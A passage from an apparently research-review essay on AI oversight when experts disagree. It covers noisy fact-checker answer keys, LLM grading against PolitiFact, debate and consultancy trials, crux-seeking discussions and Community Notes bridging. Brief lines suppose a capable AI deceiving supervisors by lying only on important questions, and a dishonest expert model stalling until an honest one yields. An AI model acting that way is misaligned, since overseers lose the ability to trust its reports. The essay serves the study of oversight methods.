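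None of these studies trained a reward model on factual claims that divide professional fact-checkers. To do so, researchers could have several fact-checkers compare pairs of chatbot answers about disputed claims and record whether each disagreement came from the evidence, the wording or the style. They could then train one reward model on the majority labels and another on all the votes, and check whether either gives paired answers closer scores on new claims that divide the fact-checkers.

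### The most a perfect model could score

When developers grade a model against fact-checkers' verdicts, errors in the verdicts count against the model. Under some strong assumptions, we can use the rate at which fact-checkers agree with each other to estimate how much these errors lower the model's score.

Suppose every claim is either true or false, two checkers agree on 64% of them, each is right with the same probability p, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

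p² + (1 − p)² = 0.64

The solution above one half is p ≈ 0.76, so a model that was always right would match either checker only about 76% of the time. If the answer key were the majority vote of three such checkers, it would be right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.86, and the same model would score about 86%.

A noisy key also makes good and mediocre models look more alike. The next table assumes the model's errors are independent of the checkers' errors.

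| Model's true accuracy | Score against one checker | Score against the majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 76% | 86% |
| 90% | 71% | 79% |
| 80% | 66% | 72% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

When graded against one checker, a perfect model and one that gets a tenth of its answers wrong score only about five points apart. With fewer than 200 claims, sampling error could easily hide that difference. The table also shows that a perfect model would match each checker 76% of the time, though the checkers match each other only 64% of the time, so a model that merely equals the human agreement rate may still have a lot of room to improve.

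The professional fact-checkers in *@Grok Is This True?* also agreed on 64.0% of posts, but they chose among more than two verdicts, so the 76% figure doesn't apply. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proves a looser limit that holds for any number of categories. It assumes that one rater being right never makes another less likely to be right. If two raters are each right with probability p, both are then right at least p² of the time. They agree whenever both are right, so p² can't exceed their agreement rate. An agreement rate of 64% therefore means that each is right at most 80% of the time.

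Disagreement among the experts who write an answer key can lower the scores of other experts graded against it. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had each labeled for nine conditions, and scored three other radiologists against the majority label. Where the original five were nearly unanimous, the other three were 95% accurate by this measure. Where the five had split three to two, accuracy fell to 63%, not far above the 50% that a coin toss would get.

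The split cases also hid a real difference in skill. When the labels were unanimous, radiologists were much better than AI models at identifying medical devices in the images, but on the three-to-two cases the models scored slightly higher. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting scores separately by level of agreement. Developers can then see where a comparison is informative, though not who was right about the split cases.

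### When the errors are shared

All these estimates are too optimistic if checkers make the same mistakes, for instance because they rely on the same expert. Suppose every checker gives the same wrong verdict on some share of claims and errs independently on the rest, as before. We can see how this affects the grades by holding the checkers' agreement at 64%. The last column describes a model that repeats the shared errors but is right on every other claim.

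| Claims with a shared error | Perfect model, against one checker | Perfect model, against the majority of three | Model that repeats the shared errors, against the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 86% | 86% |
| 10% | 65% | 73% | 83% |
| 20% | 53% | 58% | 78% |

In the bottom row, a model that is wrong about a fifth of all claims scores 20 points higher than a perfect one. Training against that key would reward the model for learning the experts' mistakes. Since agreement is 64% in every row, the developer cannot detect this problem from the agreement rate.

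Shared errors also undermine a hopeful result from Xu and colleagues, who prove that a model's agreement with human labels can serve as a lower limit on its true accuracy. They used this to argue that some language models already outperformed the average human rater at tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. The proof requires that when the human label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. That is plausible if people make random slips, but much less so if the model learned about a claim from the same articles as the fact-checkers.

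PolitiFact's withdrawn rating on the laboratory origin of COVID-19 is a likely example. A model trained on news coverage from September 2020 would probably have agreed with the rating, but its agreement would not have been further evidence that the rating was correct.

### Grading 15 models against PolitiFact

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026) graded 15 language models on 6,137 claims that PolitiFact had rated between 2007 and 2024. Each model saw the claim and who had made it, then chose one of PolitiFact's six ratings or "Not enough information". Some models could search the web. In another condition, the researchers supplied summaries of the PolitiFact articles that seemed most relevant to the claim.

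The table gives the share of claims on which each model chose PolitiFact's exact rating. A dash means the researchers did not test that model with web search.

| Model | From memory | With web search | With six PolitiFact summaries | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 77% | 86% | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 61% | 86% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32% | 29% | 84% | 83% |
| o1 | 42% | – | 87% | – |
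| DeepSeek-R1 | 31% | – | 85% | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20% | – | 41% | – |

A program that answered "False" to everything would have scored 31%, because that was PolitiFact's most common rating. Of the models in the table, only o1 clearly beat that score from memory. These models are all old now, and newer ones might do better, but even the five 2026 models that Lenz Research compared often gave different verdicts on the same claim.

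Exact matching in this test scores any mismatch with PolitiFact as a failure. The model may have the facts wrong, or it may have them right but rate the claim Half True where PolitiFact chose Mostly True. It may also be right where PolitiFact is wrong.

Careful, independent fact-checkers would probably fall well short of 100% on this test too. In Lim's comparison, *The Washington Post*'s ratings matched PolitiFact's for only 64% of shared statements, even on a scale with five points instead of six. The comparison is loose, because the Post used its own rating system while the models were given PolitiFact's definitions. But disagreement among fact-checkers can't fully explain a score of 27%, which must also reflect many plain errors or gaps in knowledge.

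GPT-4o's scores above 64% beat the Post's professional staff at predicting PolitiFact's ratings because each summary the model was given ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The database search put the right summary among the six on 98% of claims, so the model mostly had to recognize which summary matched the claim and copy its rating.

DeVerna and colleagues report that the summaries raised scores by an average of 233% on a measure that weights all six ratings equally. They conclude that the models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by how they reason about it. The experiment can't support the claim about reasoning, because a model that copies a verdict doesn't have to reason from the evidence to the rating. The result does show that current systems can reliably find and report an existing fact-check, which is useful to someone who wants to know what PolitiFact concluded.

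Web search may have helped for the same reason. GPT-4o's search version cited the exact PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers when it was given no summaries. Quelle and Bovet avoided this problem in an earlier study, *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023), by removing PolitiFact's pages from the search results. According to DeVerna and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were inconsistent on the six-point scale in that study even with search, though search helped when they chose only between true and false. The two studies also used different models, so copying alone can't account for the difference in their results.

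Even with PolitiFact's material, the best system correctly labeled only 64% of the claims rated Pants on Fire. Those misses made up about 60% of all its errors, and it seems to have labeled most of them False. This was partly because the database search was less reliable for these claims. Some models may also have classified a claim as false but not as ridiculous, and two editors could easily disagree about whether a claim is ridiculous.

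A better test would separate evidence from verdicts. Researchers could take claims that Snopes and PolitiFact both checked but rated differently, and convert the ratings to a common scale. They could then give a model the evidence from each organization's article separately, first with the rating and any concluding judgment removed, then with the rating restored. If the model's answer changes to match whichever rating it sees, a high score mostly measures copying. If it reaches the same answer from either organization's evidence, the researchers would learn how the model interprets the claim, but they would still need a reason to prefer one organization's rating before marking that answer right or wrong.

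## Does debate help people judge contested claims?

In two trials, one about COVID-19 and one about little-known technologies, debate made people more accurate than a single AI adviser did. But the adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time, which made it much easier to beat than an adviser that is usually right. Every trial so far has used questions with a recorded answer, so none shows whether debate helps when qualified experts dispute the answer.

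### Mainstream and skeptical judges

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 Americans who disagreed about COVID-19 to act as judges. Half held mainstream scientific views, and half were skeptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. Together they judged 121 claims, such as whether infected pregnant women have a higher risk of severe illness. The answer key came from CheckCOVID, a dataset of claims that experts had compared with scientific papers.

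In each session, a judge first called a claim true or false and gave a confidence rating. In a debate session, two copies of GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question either one. In a consultancy session, one copy argued for an answer picked at random, and the judge could question that copy. The copies could cite both reliable sources and misinformation, while the judges could rely only on the arguments. Afterwards, the judge gave a final verdict. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

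| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Debate's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

Debate's lead among skeptics was not statistically significant (p = 0.2). A gap this large would appear about one time in five even if the two methods worked equally well.

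Both groups gained about seven points from debate. Debate's lead over consultancy, shown in the last column, is three times as large for mainstream judges because consultancy made them worse. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, mainstream judges ended up right in 29% of sessions, compared with 47% for skeptics. The skeptics may have been warier of the AI. The difference in debate's lead between the groups is uncertain, because a direct test of it was not significant either (p = 0.13).

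Judges' confidence was also more realistic after debate than after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a judge's confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25, which is only slightly worse than the judges' score after debate and better than their score after consultancy.

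Some of debate's ten-point lead over consultancy probably comes from differences between the judges rather than from the method. All 68 judges did consultancy first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and more careful. They knew little more at the start (63.2% against 61.4%), but careful people may get more out of an argument.

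GPT-4o judged claims more accurately than people did once Rahman and colleagues gave it personas, each copied from a participant's age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. It was right 78.5% of the time when it had a persona that the debaters also knew, compared with 69.8% without one. It is unclear why the personas helped. They didn't make GPT-4o judge more like the people it was imitating. Its verdicts after debates matched theirs 66.1% of the time with a persona and 67.9% without. The result is also weak evidence about supervising a more capable system, because GPT-4o was both the judge and the debater on each side.

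### A newer trial

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, avoided the problem of practice by giving each of their 507 participants only one session. They ran five experiments, using pairs of true and false statements they wrote about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides.

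Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement, while accuracy with consultancy changed little (51.3% before and 48.8% after). But the percentages imply that the debate group had only 92 people, 53 of whom ended up right, and random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The final gap between debate and consultancy could also be due to chance. So debate moved people away from false beliefs, but there is some doubt about whether they ended up more accurate than guessing.

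Combining judges' votes helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted their votes by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. Having judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. The benefit of combining votes fits the earlier result that averaging several fact-checkers' independent scores makes them more consistent.

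Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. Without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Both models already knew most of the answers. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and older experiments support this. In reading-comprehension tests, debate helped judges who couldn't see the text the debaters were quoting. It often helped little when judges had the same information as the debaters.

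If that explanation is right, debate is a good way to inform a judge but may help a well-informed judge less. Snopes and PolitiFact already had the same facts about the congressional pay raise, so neither would have learned anything new from a debate.

Judges also respond to things unrelated to the evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. They found that tricks such as jargon and padding moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them.

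### Why is a consultant who is wrong half the time easy to beat?

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy resembles ordinary chatbot use, because a person has to decide whether to accept one model's answer. But in consultancy the model is randomly assigned an answer to defend, which is not how chatbots normally choose their answers.

Researchers make the consultant wrong half the time so that judges get helpful and misleading advice equally often, which lets researchers measure how well judges handle each. The drawback is that a judge who always trusts the consultant scores 50%, the same as guessing, whereas that judge would score 75% with a consultant that is right 75% of the time.

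We can estimate how much this matters from Rahman and colleagues' results. Their judges reached the right verdict in 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for the right answer and in 37% when it argued for the wrong one. If the consultant had been right 75% of the time and judges had reacted the same way, their accuracy would have been 0.75 × 84% + 0.25 × 37%, or about 72%.

| How often the consultant is right | A judge who always agrees with it | Rahman and colleagues' judges (estimate) |
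|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 61% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 75% | 75% | 72% |
| 90% | 90% | 79% |

These judges scored 70.1% with debate, about what they would have scored with a consultant who was right 70% of the time, and they would have scored higher with a more accurate consultant. This estimate is rough. Judges who knew that the consultant was usually right would probably trust it more, which would help them on most questions and hurt them on the rest. Its wrong answers might also be more persuasive, since *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) suggests that a model argues better for a wrong answer it has chosen than for one it was told to defend.

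The fairer comparison is open consultancy, in which the AI picks the answer it argues for. Open consultancy is much harder to beat, and a method that can't beat it may add effort without improving accuracy. Such a method could still be worth using if it catches the adviser's errors. A capable system that deceived its supervisors would presumably be honest on most questions and lie on a few important ones, so its lies would barely lower average accuracy.

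### When the adviser is usually right

Recchia and colleagues tested two simple methods against open consultancy. Neither improved accuracy overall.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They could question an AI model that answered three of the four correctly, and they knew it was usually but not always right. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both answers, which is close to a one-round debate.

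People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better to accept all of its answers. People who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The arguments did help when the model was wrong. Oversight exists for these cases, so this result may matter more than the overall figure. But Recchia and colleagues found the effect in an analysis they had not planned, and each participant faced only one question that the model got wrong, so another study needs to confirm it.

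They also read the 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20, the model simply switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both. People can be good at cross-examination, though catching contradictions would work less well against a more consistent model.

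The second study gave people more time and let them research online. It paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's reasoning and its answer, which was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also got a list of questions from GPT-4 that they could research to check its answer. Participants were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it.

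After about 16 hours of research each, participants did no better than if they had accepted every answer GPT-4 gave them. Their research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. This happened even among participants who earned a $15 bonus for nearly every correct answer.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the misplaced confidence to confirmation bias. Once people have seen an answer, they may treat any detail that checks out as support for the whole. For example, a wrong legal opinion can cite a real statute and describe it accurately, but apply it to the wrong kind of contract. Someone who looks up the statute will find that the description is accurate, and may then trust the opinion's conclusion.

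Ten more people did the same research without help from AI, and they were also right 73% of the time. Two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main study. Recchia and colleagues recruited this group separately, and ten people are too few to show that the AI's answers were useless, but the answers gave no obvious advantage.

Recchia and colleagues wrote that they knew of no published test in which an oversight method beat open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model. The newer trial by Carro and colleagues isn't such a test, because its consultants also argued for assigned answers.

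### What a critic adds

Elasky and colleagues compared debate with open consultancy, though all their judges were AI models. In their debates over programming problems and visual puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the proposed solution. In open consultancy, the model that proposed the solution defended it, with no critic.

Adding a critic raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of the five tested pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, and made no difference in the other two. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. That kind of improvement is more useful in training, because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it.

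In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. Neither condition held in the other two pairings. Without a critic, one of the unsuccessful judges, gpt-oss-20B, worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of the correct verdicts reviewed. That share fell to 16–31% with a critic, because the judge tended to summarize the critic's opinion without testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could easily check both conditions before relying on debate.

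A single critique produced nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. The theory of debate, however, relies on a series of exchanges to narrow the question. One round may be enough when a critic can point to an input that breaks a program and the judge can work through that input.

With a disputed political claim, the critic can object that an office budget isn't pay, but the judge has no such test to run to check the objection. The developer also couldn't check the first condition, that the critic is better than the judge, because that requires knowing the correct answers.

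### Looking for the crux

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, replaced the contest with a joint search for the crux, the specific premise or subquestion on which a disagreement turns. They borrowed the idea from human mediation. They gave pairs of strong AI models, which they call experts, difficult multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks and kept the 620 on which the two disagreed and one was right. The discussion then went as follows:

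1. Each expert reads the other's argument and identifies the crux.
2. It reconsiders, then keeps its own answer or adopts the other's.
3. It writes a new argument.
4. The two repeat these steps until they agree or have had five turns.
5. A weaker AI model reads the discussion and gives the final answer.

The table shows average accuracy over two pairs of experts, two judges and three benchmarks.

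| Source of the final answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge without help | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after the experts argued separately | 57.0% |
| Judge after the search for the crux | 62.1% |
| Stronger expert's first answer, without a judge | 64.6% |

The search for the crux beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations, eight of them by a statistically significant margin. Debate did badly. Exactly one of the two experts was right at the start, so a judge who chose between their answers at random would have scored 50%. Judges did better when the experts never saw each other's arguments.

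Always taking the stronger expert's first answer would have worked slightly better than looking for the crux, but a developer may not know which expert is stronger on a new kind of question. Jiang and colleagues also reran the comparison on a subset where each expert was correct about half the time, so that favouring one of them would score only 50%. Averaged over the 12 combinations, looking for the crux scored about 59% on this subset and debate scored about 42%.

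The main danger is that both experts settle on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. Leaving aside rare exceptions, the judge's accuracy is

accuracy ≈ share of questions where both experts end up right + (share where they still disagree × the judge's chance of picking the right one)

In the tests with GPT-4o-mini as judge, the experts ended up agreeing on 607 of 619 questions, and the judge accepted their joint answer 605 times. The second term was therefore close to zero, and the experts had in effect decided the answers themselves. They agreed on the wrong answer on roughly 35% of the questions, and each time an expert that had started with the right answer gave it up.

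Agreement often depended on which model changed its answer more readily. GPT-4o switched answers in 86% of its recorded decisions, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 46%. The experts' stated confidence was of little use for spotting errors, because they usually reported high confidence when they switched to a wrong answer or kept one. Carro and colleagues saw a similar effect when they required panels of identical AI judges to reach a consensus after a debate, which lowered the panels' accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

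Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are trying to find the truth. A dishonest expert could refuse to move until an honest one gave in, and the judge would see only two experts in agreement. The discussion's advantage over debate also disappeared with stronger judges, which did about three points better with debate. No people took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether a human fact-checker would benefit from this kind of discussion.

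Even so, finding the crux of the disagreement is useful for a disputed claim such as the one about the congressional pay raise. The problem is requiring the experts to keep debating until they agree. If one gives way, the judge gets a single rating from both experts and will probably accept it, even though the useful finding was that "pay raise" can be read in two ways.

### What the answer keys leave out

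All five studies scored their judges against an answer key.

| Study | Judges | Source of the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | People and AI models | Claims that experts had compared with scientific papers |
| Carro and colleagues | People and AI models | Statements that the researchers wrote, without expert review |
| Recchia and colleagues | People | Two-choice questions; specialists verified the answers in the second study |
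| Elasky and colleagues | AI models | Test cases and hidden solutions |
| Jiang and colleagues | AI models | The benchmarks' official answers |

These experiments can show whether a biased or weak judge reaches the accepted answer, but not what happens when qualified people dispute that answer. Some researchers deliberately excluded such disputes. Rahman and colleagues screened out claims that were vague or hard to verify, which would probably have ruled out the pay raise example.

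Some ambiguity got through their filter. One of the 121 claims was that "stealth transmissions" play only a minor role in the spread of COVID-19. Two epidemiologists could agree on the share of infections that come from people without symptoms and still disagree about whether it is minor. If a judge's verdict on that claim differs from the answer key, we can't tell whether the judge misunderstood the science or used a different threshold for "minor".

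Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that when a disagreement arises naturally, it is hard to guarantee that the question has a well-defined answer. Their search for the crux did worst on Humanity's Last Exam, whose answer key is disputed, scoring about 38% when GPT-4o and Claude were the experts. If some official answers in their sample were wrong, both experts may have been right to abandon them in a few of the apparent agreement traps.

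Debate can also reveal errors in the answer key. Elasky and colleagues ran debates on a programming benchmark and found places where a task's instructions didn't match the tests used to grade it. Wilde and colleagues reported that, after a review by senior fact-checkers, roughly 85% of their AI judge's "false" verdicts counted as correct or defensible, although the specialists had marked many of those claims true.

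*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people adjust their trust to match an AI adviser's reliability over a conversation only if they learn the true answers. When experts dispute a claim, nobody can give people that feedback, so they can't use it to learn whom to trust.

The closest existing work is the 2025 study of AI debaters' own beliefs, in which AI models debated 145 scenarios with subjective questions. These questions had no correct answers, so the study could measure which arguments persuaded the judge but not whether the judge should have been persuaded. The judge was an AI model instructed to stay objective, so the results don't show how experts with considered views of their own would respond.

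### An experiment with disputed claims

Researchers could test debate on disputed claims by measuring how it affects disagreement. They would first ask several professional fact-checkers to rate a large set of claims independently and explain their ratings. They would then select three groups of perhaps 100 claims each: those on which the fact-checkers agreed, those on which they disagreed about the evidence, and those on which they disagreed about what the claim meant.

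A fresh panel of equally qualified fact-checkers would then judge the claims. For each claim, the researchers would randomly assign each fact-checker to work alone, read one AI model's answer, judge a debate, or read a search for the crux. All of them would have the same amount of time and the same sources. They would give a verdict, with "can't tell" as an option, and write down the question they thought it depended on.

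The researchers would also need at least two separate debates on every claim, with the models swapping sides between them. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether a debate had settled a dispute or one debater had happened to argue better. Suppose fact-checkers working alone split 55 to 45 on a claim, so two of them agree about half the time. Of those who read the first debate, 80% choose True, and of those who read the second, 80% choose False. Two judges who read the same debate now agree 68% of the time, but two who read different debates agree only 32% of the time, so the verdict depends mostly on which debate a judge read.

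| Original fact-checkers | Result that would favour debate | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | Judges give the same verdict as before | Judges start to disagree |
| Disagreed about the evidence | Judges agree more, and both debates lead to the same verdict | Judges agree more within each debate, but the two debates lead to different verdicts |
| Disagreed about the meaning | Judges name the same crux, even if their verdicts still differ | Judges settle on one reading without learning anything new about what the speaker meant or the audience understood |

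Comparing debate with the single AI answer would show whether the second debater helps enough to justify including it. An AI adviser might produce just as much agreement because everyone accepts what it says. It would also help to compare the cruxes that the judges wrote down, since agreement for the same reason is better evidence that a question is settled than agreement on the verdict alone.

Agreement still wouldn't prove the judges were right. To test whether they were, the researchers could include some claims that experts dispute today but that forthcoming evidence should settle, such as claims about last quarter's economy that depend on statistics due for revision. They would collect all the verdicts before the revised figures came out, so that neither the judges nor the AI models could know the answer. If debate moved the judges towards the side that later proved correct, that would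 be the first direct evidence that it helps experts with a real factual dispute. The test wouldn't show whether debate helps with disputes over meaning.

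## Can oversight work without a single verdict?

A developer doesn't always need to know which verdict is right. They can ask a more precise question, train the model on the whole range of expert opinion, accept only what opposing camps both endorse, or change how they choose and reward judges. Each remedy addresses only some causes of disagreement, and most leave more questions unanswered or need more human labor.

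### Asking a more precise question

Some disagreement comes only from how the question is asked. A developer can split compound claims and specify the scale and date. The developer can also replace the rating with a descriptive verdict, which states what the fact-checker found in a sentence or two, as Full Fact and Italy's Pagella Politica do.

For the congressional pay raise, a descriptive verdict might read, "As of 2022, members' salaries had not changed since 2009. A 2022 spending bill increased their office budgets." Snopes and PolitiFact could both have published it because they accepted the same facts. When the source of a disagreement is less obvious, asking two experts to look for the crux can show which word needs defining.

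The evidence for this remedy is indirect. Of the 171 genuine differences between Snopes and PolitiFact, 98 came from the rating scale and 13 from timing. Dated, written findings should remove most of these 111 differences, which make up about 65% of the total. They might also remove many of the other 60, which were disagreements about meaning, if the writer notices both readings. This estimate assumes that two newsrooms working separately would mention the same facts, which Lee and colleagues did not test.

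Differences in standards can return when fact-checkers decide what to include in a descriptive verdict. One might leave out the office budgets as irrelevant, while another might put them first. Grading an AI model's answer against the verdict also takes judgment. A developer could turn the verdict into a checklist, with items such as whether the answer mentions that salaries stayed the same. But HealthBench used such written criteria, and its physicians still disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

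Descriptive verdicts suit what fact-checkers want from AI tools. Those whom Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted explanations that trace the reasoning, cite specific evidence, and point out uncertainty and missing information. The remedy barely reduces coverage, because someone can write a finding about almost any claim, but it requires more labor. Splitting a claim into three parts and hiring three raters for each takes nine ratings instead of three, and someone must still decide how to recombine them.

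### Training on the spread of ratings

If experts still disagree about a well-worded question, the developer can keep the disagreement in the training data. The developer also has to use the spread of ratings when calculating the reward. Otherwise, a chatbot trained to score highly may give the majority's answer almost every time, even if the data records every vote.

Suppose 60% of raters think Trump's award for donating land counts as an award "on environmental protection" and 40% think it doesn't. A reward model predicts how each group would rate three answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

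| Answer | Larger group | Smaller group | Average of all raters | Lower of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the award and explains it | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.3 |
| Flatly denies it | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.2 |
| Gives both readings | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.6 |

A chatbot trained on the average of the two groups' ratings learns to give the first answer. If it is trained on the lower of the two ratings instead, it learns to give both readings.

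Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose something similar for an AI model that writes corrections to social media posts. Their reward model would predict how different kinds of users would rate a correction, and a formula would combine the predictions into a score for broad appeal. This is a research proposal without results. The best evidence that a model could make such predictions comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose reward models were better at identifying divisive pairs when they predicted a spread of ratings.

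This remedy suits disagreements about meaning or values, where the smaller group has a defensible view. It can do harm when that group has missed a fact, because the model then learns to present a mistake as a legitimate reading. Developers therefore need to ask raters for reasons as well as ratings. The method doesn't reduce coverage, but it needs several ratings for each training example and a way to tell the groups apart.

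### Reporting the dispute or declining to answer

An AI model can also tell the user that sources disagree, or decline to answer. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, trained four language models to choose between these responses when a search returns conflicting documents. The model works in three steps:

1. It marks each document as supporting an answer, partly supporting one or irrelevant.
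2. It decides how the documents relate to one another: no conflict, complementary information, conflicting opinions or findings, outdated information, or misinformation.
3. It writes an answer with citations, or refuses because the evidence is insufficient.

The right response depends on the kind of conflict. A balanced summary suits a dispute between researchers, but misinformation calls for a clear correction.

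Mishra and colleagues tested the models on 736 questions, including 128 that the documents could not answer. They scored refusals by F1, which is high only if a model refuses most of the questions it should and few of the others. The untrained models scored at most 0.43, and the trained ones at least 0.83. The trained models chose correctly between answering and refusing on 93% to 98% of questions, whereas a model that never refused would have done so on 82.6%. Models can therefore learn when to abstain, at least when evidence is missing. The test is weaker evidence about disputes between experts, where there may be plenty of evidence on both sides.

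Judging whether a model had handled a conflict properly was harder. Human reviewers agreed with each other fairly well (kappa 0.67), but a panel of three AI judges agreed with the humans at only 0.41. This agreement was lowest on misinformation and on complementary information. The misinformation result is worrying because an AI judge that doesn't recognize misinformation could reward a balanced summary of a falsehood. However, only 5% of the benchmark questions involved misinformation, so the result may depend on few examples.

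Reviewers agreed much more closely on what kind of conflict the documents contained, with a kappa of 0.92 when they screened the benchmark and 0.77 for the training data. Developers might therefore get more reliable labels by asking experts to identify the kind of conflict than by asking them to grade a response to it.

An answer that lists several views doesn't prove that the model recognized a real dispute. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) examines a model that had learned to open its answers to political prompts by acknowledging complexity and listing perspectives. It argues that this training left the model's partisan structure intact. A model with this habit may also list perspectives on a question that the evidence has settled.

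Developers can design the reward to discourage guessing. Suppose a model gets 1 point when a randomly chosen judge agrees with its verdict, loses 3 when the judge disagrees, and gets 0 for abstaining. It should then answer only if it predicts that more than 75% of judges would agree. On a claim that splits judges 55 to 45, siding with the majority would score 0.55 − 3 × 0.45 = −0.80 on average, so abstaining is better.

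Abstaining can greatly reduce coverage. Allen and colleagues' three fact-checkers were unanimous on 49.3% of articles, so a model that answered only when all three agreed would decline to answer on about half of them. If only two had to agree, it would decline on 8.7%. Either rule takes three ratings per article to set up.

### How Community Notes looks for agreement

Bridging means accepting a judgment only when people who usually disagree both endorse it. The largest system that works this way is Community Notes, which Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described when they worked at Twitter, now X. Contributors rate a proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The algorithm then predicts each rating:

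predicted rating = general average + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The general average reflects how readily people rate notes helpful, and the rater term reflects how generous this rater is. The algorithm learns the viewpoint numbers from past ratings, without labels for who is on the left or right. If the rater and the note are on the same side, the product of their viewpoint numbers is positive and raises the predicted rating. The note term is the approval that the other terms can't explain.

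The algorithm finds the numbers that best fit the ratings, with a penalty on large ones. The penalty on the note term is five times the penalty on viewpoints, so the algorithm attributes approval to a shared viewpoint whenever it can. Twitter originally displayed a note if its term reached 0.40. X still uses that threshold and has added other conditions.

In a simplified example, two notes each have 20 ratings, 16 of them helpful. The general average is 0.2, every rater term is 0, and each rater's viewpoint is either +1 or −1.

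| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the +1 camp | 16 of 16 | 8 of 10 |
| Helpful ratings from the −1 camp | 0 of 4 | 8 of 10 |
| Note's viewpoint | About 0.5 | 0 |
| Note term without the penalty | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Note term with the penalty | About 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Displayed | No | Yes |

Without the penalty, the formula predicts note A's ratings exactly, giving 0.2 + 0 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for the first camp and 0.2 + 0 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for the second. For note B, it predicts 0.2 + 0 + 0.6 + 0 = 0.8 for both camps, which is their average rating.

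The penalty then lowers both note terms. Laprevotte (2026) calculates in *Needs More Ratings* that the penalty has the same effect as adding about nine ratings of zero helpfulness, so note B's term becomes 0.6 × 20/29 ≈ 0.41. With ten ratings in the same proportions, note B's term would be 0.32 and X would not display the note. In a simple vote, notes A and B would have scored the same.

Bridging mainly addresses differences in standards and values, since a note needs approval from people who apply different ones. It can also help when people disagree about what a claim means, because the written note they rate can explain both readings, though bridging itself adds no evidence.

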